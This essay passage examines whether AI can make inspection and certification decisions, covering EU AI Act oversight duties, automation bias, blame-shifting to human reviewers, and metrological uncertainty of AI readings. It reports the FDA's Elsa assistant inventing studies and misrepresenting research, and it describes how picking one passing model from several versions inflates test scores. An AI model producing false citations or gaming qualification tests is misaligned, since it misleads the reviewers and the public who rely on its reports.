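The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias, especially where the system supplies information or recommendations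 for a human decision. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A weld inspector using the software from the earlier examples would benefit from all of this, but the Act probably doesn't require it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Article 6 and two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party conformity assessment. Pressure equipment is a listed product, but software that reads scans of a pressure vessel is part of the inspector's equipment, not of the vessel. On a plain reading, Annex I therefore doesn't make the software high-risk.

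Annex III lists sensitive uses instead of products. It does not list inspection or certification as such, but some tools may still qualify. The annex covers safety components in the management and operation of gas and electricity supply, which could include AI that continuously monitors a pipeline. A tool that reads a pipeline's scans once every few years is harder to fit into that category. The annex also covers certain uses of AI in education, vocational training and employment, so software that marks inspectors' exams might fall under Article 14 even though the software that reads the reactor weld does not.

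The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet in any case. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, also gives December 2027 for specified uses in the assessment of people. For most inspection software, then, the accreditation standards matter more than Article 14.

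### Reasons for keeping a person

The first reason accreditors give is competence, which the standards treat as something people have. ISO's new standard for certifying people defines ability as a "person's capacity to perform a task". The inspection standard offers a better argument than this definition, which doesn't show that software would judge badly. According to NATA, inspectors must know, as far as the inspection requires, how the product is made and used, what defects can occur in service, and how significant a departure from normal use is. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) notes that the new definition of inspection explicitly combines measurement with professional judgement. An inspector who learns that a vessel will bear heavier loads than its designers assumed can reassess a crack that is within the limit. A model trained to recognise echoes doesn't have that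 information unless somebody supplies it, and somebody must also have tested how the model uses it.

The argument from professional judgement is strongest in unusual cases. If the only question is whether a crack is deeper than 5 mm, a good test can show whether the software measures depth well enough, and the limit already reflects knowledge of how vessels fail. People who favour automated decisions can therefore accept the argument and still want routine cases automated.

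Impartiality is a less convincing reason to prefer people. The inspection standard forbids paying staff in ways that influence results because inspectors can want a bonus or fear losing a client. Software has no such motives, but its developers might. A vendor whose customers complain about false alarms has a reason to make the model mark fewer signals, which would let more cracks through. The draft standard for certifying people treats bias from AI as a risk to impartiality. A human decision-maker protects against a biased model only if they can detect the bias.

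A manufacturer whose vessel fails inspection may also want to contest the result. The inspection standard requires a documented appeals procedure in which people who took no part in the original decision decide the appeal or approve its outcome. Running a frozen model again on the same scan would return the same answer. A different model could give a different answer, but someone would still have to work out which was right.

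A compromise in which software decides and the manufacturer can request a human review would mostly correct the less dangerous errors in product certification. A manufacturer has good reason to appeal if the software rejects a sound vessel, but no reason to appeal if it passes a cracked one. The people who will work beside the vessel usually don't know there was a decision to contest. To catch a wrong pass, a person therefore has to review the case before the certificate is issued. This seems to be the best argument for involving a person in every decision, and it holds even if the person is no more accurate than the software overall, as long as he or she sometimes catches defects the software missed.

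Finally, when a named person makes the decision, regulators, clients and accident investigators have someone to question. An inspector can explain why a signal looked harmless, and the inspection body can retrain that inspector or withdraw their authorisation. But questioning helps only if the inspector formed their own view. An inspector who accepted the depth of 4.6 mm because it was on the screen can explain very little about the crack.

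### The FDA and Elsa

When a regulator reviews new products, as in certification, staff gather and read evidence and authorised officials then decide. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which rules on drugs and medical devices, introduced an AI assistant called Elsa. It is based on a large language model, software that generates text, and helps staff to read, write and summarise. The agency's examples included summarising reports of side effects and comparing product labels. It said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and to identify high-priority targets for inspection. Elsa was decision support in the accreditors' terms, because it had no authority to approve anything.

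In July 2025, CNN reported that current and former FDA officials had seen Elsa cite studies that didn't exist and misrepresent real research. Some said they had to spend time checking its output, and that it couldn't help with much of the review work because it lacked access to important documents, including companies' submissions. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could invent facts, as other language models can. The commissioner, Marty Makary, told CNN that he hadn't heard those particular concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool.

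The report relied largely on unnamed officials, gave no error rate and didn't link any invented study to an approval. It still offers some support for keeping people in charge, since staff recognised false output that an automated process might have passed on. Makary replied that using the tool was voluntary, which lets reviewers who distrust it avoid it but doesn't protect patients whose reviewers trust it too much.

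An invented study is also one of the easier errors to catch, because a reviewer can look for the study and fail to find it. If a summary leaves out a real side effect, the reviewer has to read the original reports to discover the omission, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Omissions are similarly hard to notice when software suggests which factories to inspect. Officials can question why a factory is on the list, but they have less reason to think about one the software never suggested.

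### When AI has already shaped the evidence

This difficulty leads to the main objection to the accreditors' position, which is that AI can prepare the evidence so thoroughly that the person with the authority to decide has little left to decide. If an inspector in EPRI's field trial had read only what the software flagged, the inspector would still have formally made the decision to pass the reactor head, but the software alone would have cleared nearly all the data.

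The recruitment systems that Punzi and colleagues describe work in much the same way. AI extracts information from applications, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final choice. Staff who look only at the shortlist cannot choose anyone the system left off it. The AI Act classes such screening as high-risk even though a person makes the final decision, so European lawmakers evidently did not think that this decision removes the danger from the earlier steps.

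UKAS and DAkkS ban delegating decisions to AI, but that is only part of their advice. They also ask for stronger safeguards as a body relies more on AI in critical steps. Their suggested safeguards include human oversight, checking AI results against established procedures, and staff who are competent to detect errors and anomalies. The requirement to validate the system applies even when a person signs the certificate.

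In prescreening, the inspector sees only what the software flags, so protection against missed flaws has to come mainly from validation. Someone could also cross-check by reading a sample of the data the software set aside. Suppose an inspector reads 10% of it at random and recognises 80% of the flaws there. The chance of catching any particular crack that the software missed is then 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. Such a sample gives little protection to a single vessel, although over many vessels it could reveal that the software misses more than its qualification test suggested. UKAS and DAkkS set no sample size and no limit on how much data a system may withhold. They leave both to the assessment body and its accreditor, which is understandable in guidance for every kind of assessment but gives a weld inspector little specific guidance. UKAS plans to add case studies, which could supply some of the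 missing detail.

The human decision is easier to defend as a judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient than as a claim that the signer has seen everything. Certification decision-makers have always relied on readings that they didn't repeat, and they can assess whether AI readings are sufficient evidence too. A reviewer could ask whether the software's qualification covered this type of weld, whether the vendor has changed the model since, and whether the software flagged an unusually small share of the data. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the reviewer can refuse the certificate or order a full reading, even if they haven't found a crack.

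That would be a real decision, but it requires a reviewer who understands the software's limits, an employer who accepts the delay when the reviewer refuses a certificate, and a file that contains the right information. A reviewer who receives only a clean inspection report and a depth of 4.6 mm has no basis for asking any of these questions.

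## The case against relying on a human signature

Sceptics of human oversight think that even reviewers with a complete file often fail to notice when the software is wrong, because they tend to follow the machine. The sceptics' argument goes as follows:

1. Reviewers cannot reliably detect the machine's errors.
2. People who write rules requiring human review take it for granted that reviewers can.
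3. The rules therefore make it easier to adopt a faulty system without making it safer, and they shift the blame for its errors to the reviewer.

If this is right, a signature by itself is no reason to trust a result.

### Rules that require oversight

Green (2021) makes the fullest version of the argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on algorithms in government, many about courts, police or welfare agencies. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 call for a person to keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

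A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because one click by an employee may be enough. Discretion gives the employee real power, but in most of the studies Green cites, people tended to overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases. None of the seven texts defines "meaningful" involvement, though they generally call for a reviewer who understands the system and weighs all the evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust the advice more even when it was wrong, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

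Green's most useful example for certification is a 2016 case, *Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it sometimes does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

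The same objection applies to accreditors who allow AI as one input among others. If the software's reading of 4.6 mm never affects whether a weld passes, the inspection body has no reason to buy the software. If the reading does affect some verdicts, it has to be accurate, and allowing the inspector to disagree with it doesn't make it accurate.

Green's evidence about people is harder to apply to inspection. A judge can't check whether a defendant will be arrested next year, but an inspector who doubts a crack depth can return to the signals and measure again. Inspectors might therefore catch more errors than judges do. The second premise applies more easily, since the accreditation standards reserve certain decisions for competent people without requiring evidence that those people can catch a model's mistakes.

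### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control, and this protects the technology and the people who designed and run it.

Elish's main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve then stuck open and let more water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They then switched off the emergency pumps that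 had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room and the managers who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

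Three Mile Island is evidence about blame but not about automation bias. The operators overruled an automatic system that was responding correctly, so a defender of automation could cite the same accident. Green's example is closer to the sceptics' worry. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

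Something similar could happen in weld inspection. A vendor would set the threshold above which the software marks a signal, and the inspection body would decide how many welds an inspector must check per shift. If a crack went unmarked and the vessel failed, the inspector's name would be on the report. Elish and Green chose their cases to illustrate the pattern, so their cases aren't evidence of how often it occurs. Whether a court would also hold the inspector liable is a separate question. Green would still hold inspectors responsible for errors they could reasonably have been expected to catch.

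### Telling reviewers about the bias

One response is to warn reviewers that they may rely on the machine too much. European lawmakers took this approach in Article 14 of the AI Act. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Most weld inspection software probably falls outside Article 14, but an inspection body that tried to manage the bias through warnings would run into the same problems.

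The main problem is that Article 14 places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The duty falls on the company that supplies the AI, which controls the screen design and the instructions. Automation bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving that organisation a matching duty, although the article doesn't mention the bias. They also fear that suppliers will simply add a notice to the manual.

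Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision rarely proves bias, since reviewers also make mistakes for other reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions for signs of inattention. People don't even agree on the right answer for many decisions, such as whether a hiring process was fair.

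Weld inspection has the advantage that AI readings can be checked against the true size of a flaw. A laboratory can measure a crack's depth by cutting up the weld, and test blocks contain flaws of known size. An inspection body could therefore give its inspectors test scans with wrong AI readings and count how many of those readings they accept. The count would be better evidence of their reliance on the software than a signed form confirming that they had read the warning.

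Warnings can also make reviewers too quick to reject the machine's output. Suppliers who want to show that reviewers aren't following the machine blindly might design systems that encourage disagreement. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the resulting errors would harm the organisation using the system and the people its decisions affect. Weld inspectors, for example, would condemn sound vessels and might also dismiss cracks that the machine had marked correctly.

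### When a second check backfires

Adding another person can do harm, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He wrote it after the attacks of September 11, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. He warned that extra guards could make a facility less secure in three ways. They may share a weakness that defeats all of them at once (common-mode error), each may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and managers who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation).

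All three have counterparts in inspection. If an inspector and a certification reviewer work from the same AI output, an error in it can mislead them both. Each may also assume that the other has looked at the raw signals. A plant may accept a less thoroughly tested model because a person will check its output, which is the false sense of security that Green describes.

The amount of harm depends on numbers that nobody had measured. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards fail independently, two at 60% each are together 1 − 0.4² = 84% effective. Three are 83% effective, and six are useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes one small change, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Three guards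 are then about 90% effective. With a reduction of 5%, a somewhat larger force is almost fully effective.

Bunn concluded that Sagan had given a warning but hadn't shown that extra guards are useless, and he recommended collecting data from mock attacks. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error, but it was built on Sagan's assumptions and can only show what follows from them.

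Even in Sagan's pessimistic illustration, the second guard helps. Most certificates involve only an inspector and a reviewer, so shirking alone is a weak argument against the reviewer. Common-mode error is a stronger argument because the calculation multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common outside cause. If an inspector overlooks a crack because the software left it unmarked, the software's failure has induced the inspector's. Hiding the software's marks until the inspector has read the scan could prevent this. If the probe lost contact with the metal, the crack may be missing from the data, and then neither the software nor a second reader can find it.

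### Review as a control that needs testing

Engineers and drug developers have recently made a similar argument without opposing AI. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, observes that a record of human acceptance shows that someone with authority approved an item, not that the item is correct. Tan therefore wants engineers to decide for each piece of work whether AI should take part, what evidence would justify accepting its output, and what happens if that evidence is missing. The right check may be a person's judgement or an automatic test, depending on the case.

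Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that generated the part's geometry had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone could use it. Later, the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer. Rules fixed in advance didn't allow a pass based on acceptable stresses alone, so the question went to an engineer. The demonstration didn't measure how well reviewers catch errors, and Tan relies on earlier research into automation bias for that.

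Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) argue in *VITAL* that human review is itself a control, and that an organisation should validate it as part of the workflow. They come from AstraZeneca, IQVIA, NVIDIA and a university, and their framework covers AI agents used in drug development. They assess how much harm the AI could do without any safeguards before they consider what human review contributes. An inspection body that followed this order would first ask what happens if the software misses a deep crack, and then how much the inspector reduces that risk. *VITAL* is a proposal based on a review of sources and 18 expert interviews, and it includes no test of reviewers either.

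Validation would have to account for the time reviewers actually get. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, reviewers must skip or rush items. Naito cites research finding that American patent examiners search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity, after promotions that cut their hours per application.

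The theory is mainly about fields where anyone can submit work, and Naito excludes cases like AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. Weld inspection also seems to fall outside it, because an inspection body chooses how many contracts to accept. But the pressure on L remains, because plants buy prescreening software to cut review from days to hours and so have little reason to spend the saved time checking the software.

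### Loss of skill

Using the machine may also make reviewers worse at their job. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, cited by Green, that automating part of a task can erode the skills people need for the rest. Before the AI Act, the European Parliament warned in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier that people would miss opportunities to gain experience. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (Bertović, 2025) lists skill degradation among the major challenges of AI in NDT. This shows that specialists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how much skill inspectors lose.

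Relying on the software could plausibly weaken analysts' ability to search through ordinary data. In EPRI's field trial, the software passed about 2% of the data to a person. Analysts who worked this way for years would get plenty of practice at judging suspicious signals, and might even improve at it, but they would get very little practice at searching through ordinary ones. People are comparatively poor at searching anyway, so the loss may not matter much while the software works well. It would matter when the plant needs somebody to read all the data, for example because a software update has voided the model's qualification, or to check a sample of the data the software set aside.

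An employer could check whether its inspectors are losing skill by having them read full scans of test blocks without AI every year or two and comparing the scores with their earlier ones. Until someone publishes such results, skill loss in weld inspection remains a reasonable hypothesis. If it is correct, the results of testing inspectors and software together will also become outdated, because the inspectors' skills will change even if the model is frozen.

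### Keeping AI out, or testing the pair

The sceptics' argument can lead to different policies, one of which is to keep AI out of consequential judgements. Green supports outright bans for a few uses, such as facial recognition by police, which he considers unjust even when the software is accurate. He would also leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. An inspection body might exclude AI from deciding whether a cracked vessel can stay in service under unusual loads.

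A general policy of excluding AI from inspection also assumes that people working alone do well enough, which the argument about signatures doesn't show. If reviewers fail to correct a poor model, that is a good reason not to use that model, but it isn't a reason to reject one that finds more cracks than inspectors do. Green himself would let algorithms make most or all of a decision when they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Comparing a crack's depth with a limit fits that description, so on this point he is closer to people who want validated AI to judge than to the accreditors.

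The other policy allows AI to assist with a judgement only after the institution has tested the person and the machine together. Green puts the burden of proof on the institution, which should assume oversight doesn't work until it has evidence otherwise. He suggests running experiments first with laypeople, because these are cheap, and then with practitioners, and continuing to monitor the system once it is in use. A government agency would also have to publish its justification and get public approval. In certification, the accreditor is the obvious body to review such evidence.

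The blind test at Ringhals came close to this, but the examiners started only after the model had found every flaw, so none of them had to find one it had missed. The test could show whether they handled the model's marks correctly, but not whether they would notice a missed flaw. To test that, the qualification body would have to include some scans in which a real flaw is unmarked, and give the examiners the full data.

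### Replies in defence of the signature

Defenders of human review can answer that even a reviewer who misses most of the software's errors can still improve the result, though by a small margin. Suppose software marks 90 out of 100 cracks, and a reviewer with access to the full data finds two of the other ten. Together they catch 92, provided the reviewer doesn't dismiss any of the 90 correct marks. If the reviewer dismisses two of those, the total falls back to 90. Sceptics would reply that the calculation must use the model the plant actually buys, which may be worse than the one it would have insisted on without a human check.

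Another reply is that removing the person removes someone who can stop the process. An inspector may notice that the technician scanned the wrong weld, or that a drawing is out of date, and refuse to sign. Green agrees that simply removing human oversight is the wrong answer. This is a reason to have a competent person present with the authority to stop the work, but it doesn't show that the person has verified the crack depth, and a certificate shouldn't imply that they have.

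The signature may also make the reviewer more careful. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability for the outcome among the factors that affect automation bias, so relieving inspectors of all blame could make their checks worse. A fair arrangement would probably hold inspectors responsible for errors they had the time, data and training to catch, and hold their employer and the vendor responsible for the rest.

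The first premise, that reviewers cannot reliably detect the machine's errors, most needs evidence. Green's documents support the second premise well, and the accident histories make the shifting of blame believable. But his evidence on how people perform comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory tasks. To test the first premise for welds, researchers would have to give qualified inspectors real scans with known AI errors, both missed cracks and wrong depths, and compare their results with those of the same inspectors working unaided and of the software alone.

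## Whether an AI output can be a traceable measurement result

The researchers in such an experiment would need to know each crack's true depth to recognise a wrong reading. Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for establishing such a value and for stating how far off it may be. A laboratory has to follow the same rules to report the AI's own reading as a measurement result.

### What a measurement result needs

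Most of these rules come from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, which a joint committee of international organisations publishes alongside a vocabulary, the VIM. A steel shaft illustrates them more simply than a weld. Suppose a camera system measures the shaft's diameter, and the specification allows at most 10.00 mm. (The figures are again hypothetical.)

The laboratory has to start by defining the quantity. "The diameter" is too vague, because a real shaft is slightly oval and expands as it warms up. A usable definition might be the mean diameter halfway along the shaft at 20 °C. The laboratory then needs a measurement model, the formula that turns what the instruments register into the result:

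diameter = (pixels between the edges) × (millimetres per pixel) × (temperature correction)

The inputs need calibration. A technician finds the millimetres per pixel by photographing a gauge whose diameter a calibration laboratory has measured. The temperature comes from a calibrated thermometer. But no calibration certificate covers the pixel count, whose accuracy depends on how well the software locates the edges of the shaft. An AI model would typically take over that step.

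Finally, the laboratory draws up an uncertainty budget, which lists everything that could make the result wrong and by how much. The GUM expresses each entry as a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. To combine independent entries, the laboratory adds their squares and takes the square root. If locating the edges contributes 0.016 mm, the scale contributes 0.012 mm and everything else is negligible, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.016² + 0.012²) = 0.02 mm.

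### A shaft close to the limit

The system now reads 9.98 mm, which is one standard deviation below the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the laboratory knows nothing else about the shaft, passing it carries about a 16% risk that it is really too thick.

A laboratory that finds this too risky can leave a guard band, a margin between the limit and the highest reading it accepts. With a guard band of 0.04 mm, it accepts readings only up to 9.96 mm. A reading of 9.96 mm is two standard deviations below the limit, so an accepted shaft has at most about a 2.3% chance of being too thick. JCGM 106, the GUM's companion document on conformity assessment, sets out the calculation. ILAC-G8, the accreditors' guidance on decision rules, lists a guard band of this width, about twice the standard uncertainty, as an option. According to ILAC's *AIC Update*, a revision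 of G8 was under way in October 2025, and metrologists were also discussing a new definition of measurement uncertainty.

Suppose the laboratory replaces its edge-finding software with a trained model, and the model adds a random error with a standard uncertainty of 0.03 mm that nobody has noticed. The true combined uncertainty is then √(0.02² + 0.03²), or about 0.036 mm. The laboratory still accepts shafts that read up to 9.96 mm, but a reading of 9.96 mm is now only 1.1 standard deviations below the limit, and the chance that a shaft with that reading is too thick has risen from 2.3% to about 13%. If the laboratory knew about the extra error, it could restore the original risk by accepting nothing above 9.93 mm, but it would then reject more good shafts.

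A constant error would do more damage. If the model always measures polished shafts 0.03 mm too small, one it measures at 9.96 mm is probably about 9.99 mm thick and has about a 31% chance of exceeding the limit.

The risk also depends heavily on the assumption that the laboratory knows nothing else. JCGM 106 allows the laboratory to use what it knows about production. If the factory's shafts average 9.94 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, the risk at a reading of 9.96 mm is only about 0.02%, and the model's random error raises it to about 0.08%. Good production can therefore keep the buyer's risk low even when the measurement is mediocre. But an independent laboratory often tests a single item from a manufacturer it knows little about, so it cannot count on this protection.

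### What a trained model adds to the budget

The example makes the AI's contribution look like one more line in the budget. In principle it is, at least for models that output a number. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, conclude that the GUM can in principle cover any such model. They work at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national metrology institute, and their paper mainly concerns models that sort things into categories. For those models they list five sources of uncertainty:

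- errors in the training data, including the labels;
- ambiguity, where the same input could belong to more than one category;
- the choice of one type of model over another;
- the parameters that the model has learned;
- measurement errors in the new data.

A conventional formula has some of these problems too, but one derived from physics has no training data. A model that sizes cracks learns from scans labelled with crack depths. If the labels come from inspectors who tend to underestimate deep cracks, the model will learn to underestimate them too. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but a shared tendency to underestimate does not. It can also go unnoticed in testing, because a model that has learned the inspectors' bias will score well against test labels from the same inspectors.

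Labels therefore need a calibration chain. BIPM (2026) quotes Louise Wright of NPL, who chairs an international task group on trustworthy AI, as saying that the principles of metrology can apply to AI, for example by ensuring that training and test data are traceable. For cracks, this could mean cutting up some of the welds and measuring the depths under a calibrated microscope. If a laboratory can do this for only one of the two sets, it should probably choose the test set, because testing a model against true depths shows its error even if the training labels were poor. Good training labels alone leave that error unknown.

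Ambiguity is harder to remove. Two cracks of different depths can return nearly the same echo, and no amount of training will enable a model to distinguish them if the scan doesn't contain the necessary information. That requires different data, such as a scan from a second angle.

Errors that vary with the input are the part of an uncertainty budget most likely to be wrong. A micrometer is roughly as accurate on one shaft as on the next, but a trained model may do well on matt steel and badly on polished steel. Suppose nine shafts in ten are matt and the rest are polished, and the model's standard uncertainty is 0.01 mm on matt shafts and 0.09 mm on polished ones. Over the whole test set this comes to √(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09²) = 0.03 mm. A laboratory that enters 0.03 mm in its budget and lowers its acceptance limit to 9.93 mm will be too strict with the matt shafts, while a polished shaft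 measured at that limit would still have about a 22% chance of being too thick. The laboratory needs a separate figure for each kind of surface, which requires someone to think of testing surface finish.

Nobody can test every condition, so the laboratory also needs a warning when a shaft is unlike anything in the training data. Some models provide one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) explains that a Gaussian process, for example, estimates its own error partly from how well the training data cover the case. A standard neural network gives no such warning unless its developers add one. The article also describes an ASME subcommittee that is developing standards for assessing the credibility of machine learning in simulations of physical processes, not in reading scans.

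### Calibrating the whole system

A laboratory could avoid most of this analysis by treating the camera, the lighting and the model as one instrument. It would measure shafts of known diameter, subtract the known values from the readings, and enter the average error, the spread of the errors and the uncertainty of the reference diameters in its uncertainty budget. It would not need to know which of the five sources an error came from. Laboratories already calibrate instruments whose inner workings they can't inspect, and defenders of AI measurement can fairly ask for the same treatment.

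Errors between calibration points are harder to predict for a neural network than for a thermometer. A thermometer that is accurate at 10 °C and at 20 °C is very probably accurate at 15 °C. Images vary in far more ways than temperatures do, and a neural network's error can jump between two images that look almost identical to a person. In *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*, Thiel (2025), who works at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, warns that neural networks are sensitive to even minor disturbances in their input and may therefore be too unstable for some problems. Calibrating the whole system is still reasonable if the laboratory keeps the conditions narrow, with fixed lighting, one type of steel and a small range of diameters. A model meant to measure any part in any light would need too many reference parts for this approach to be practical.

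### How far to trust the uncertainty a model reports

Developers can also make a model estimate the uncertainty of each reading. One method is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their readings differ. Another method, conformal prediction, uses examples that the developers kept out of training. If 95% of the errors on those examples are smaller than 0.05 mm, the software reports each later reading with an interval of plus or minus 0.05 mm. About 95% of these intervals should then contain the true value, as long as the new parts resemble the examples.

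The most thorough recent test of such methods by metrologists used medical data. PTB, NPL, the French institute LNE and other partners studied models that either estimated blood pressure or detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, using the pulse signal from a light sensor on the skin, like the one in a smartwatch. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and gives an example much like the shaft, in which a doctor prescribes a drug if a measured value exceeds a limit. If a stated 95% interval contains the true value only 80% of the time, the doctor will be more confident than the measurement justifies.

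For atrial fibrillation, methods that adjust a model's probabilities after training made them reliable overall, but not for each category. The probabilities fitted the more common category best. The same thing could easily happen in inspection, where almost all signals are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 signals come from cracks, and a model assigns a 95% probability to every answer it gives. If it is right about 940 of the 980 harmless signals and 10 of the 20 cracks, it is right 950 times in total, which matches the 95%, even though it is right about only half of the cracks.

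For blood pressure, all the models and methods gave unreliable uncertainties when checked on small groups of readings. The results were worst for people whose data wasn't in the training set, and adjusting the uncertainties after training generally didn't help for them. Harris and colleagues point out that data from new people may violate the assumptions behind some of the methods. Inspection is similar because a model is nearly always used on welds and plants that were not in its training data.

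They also note that nobody has a robust way to measure whether the uncertainty of a single reading is right, although doctors and inspectors usually have to act on a single reading. Pulse signals are noisier than a photograph of a shaft in good light, so the numbers shouldn't carry over directly. But the findings are a good reason not to copy a model's own uncertainty onto a certificate until someone has checked that uncertainty separately on cracked metal and sound metal, and on parts from a new source.

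### When the answer is yes or no

Much inspection software reports a category, such as "crack" or "no crack", instead of a number. The VIM calls a category without magnitude a nominal property, and its current edition notes that measurement "does not apply to nominal properties". Bilson and colleagues report that metrologists disagree about this. Some publications from the US institute NIST treat assigning a category as a measurement, and the committee responsible for the VIM is discussing a chapter on the subject for the next edition. The VIM defines metrological traceability as a property of measurement results, so under the current edition an inspection body can't strictly claim traceability for the bare finding that a weld has a crack.

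Decisions under JCGM 106 also assign a category, since a shaft either conforms or doesn't, but they do so by comparing a measured quantity with a fixed limit, which requires no training. Bilson and colleagues therefore consider JCGM 106 insufficient for trained classifiers. They propose that a model should report a probability for every category, which later calculations can use as they would a measurement uncertainty. Metrologists haven't agreed how to condense those probabilities into one figure. If a model gives a signal a 90% probability of being a crack and a 10% probability of being harmless, two of the statistics the paper reviews, entropy and Wilcox's variation ratio, are 0.47 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 1 (complete ignorance).

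NDT specialists take a more practical approach. They measure the sizes of the flaws in a set of specimens with ordinary traceable methods, then count how many the inspection finds. This gives the probability of detection, the chance of finding a flaw of a given size. This probability normally rises with flaw size, so a full study produces a curve.

A common shortcut is to test flaws of a single size. If an inspection finds 29 out of 29, specialists accept with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of flaws of that size. By the formula used earlier for PNNL's 40 flaws, an inspection that detects only 90% would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Twenty-eight flaws would be too few, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052, above the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows. If the inspection misses one flaw, it needs 45 detections out of 46 to support the same claim. Even an inspection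 that detects 98% of the flaws has only a 56% chance of finding all 29.

The calculation assumes 29 independent trials, and this assumption is easy to break by accident with a frozen model. If the model reads one scan 29 times, the readings will be identical and amount to a single trial. Twenty-nine scans of one crack, or 29 artificial variations on it, aren't much better. The developers must also have kept the test flaws out of the training data.

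A subtler problem arises when a developer tests several versions of a model and picks one that passes. Suppose ten versions take the same kind of test, and each has a true detection rate of 90% and therefore a 4.7% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰, or about 38%. The developer could then sell that version with its perfect score without intending to deceive anyone. A qualification body can prevent this by keeping its specimens secret and limiting the number of attempts. It also has to count false calls.

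### Frozen models and models that keep learning

All these tests apply only to the version of the model that was tested. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate software changes before using them, and EPRI's retraining of its model on site shows how soon a plant may want such a change. The most detailed rules on the subject come from legal metrology, which covers legally regulated measuring instruments such as petrol pumps and electricity meters.

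The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) revised D 31, its document on software in measuring instruments, in 2023. Thiel explains that the revised document distinguishes device-specific parameters from type-specific ones. Device-specific parameters belong to a single instrument. A technician may adjust them without recertification, for example in a daily recalibration, if the change leaves a record and doesn't alter how the instrument functions. Type-specific parameters are identical in every instrument of a type, and changing them requires a certified software update.

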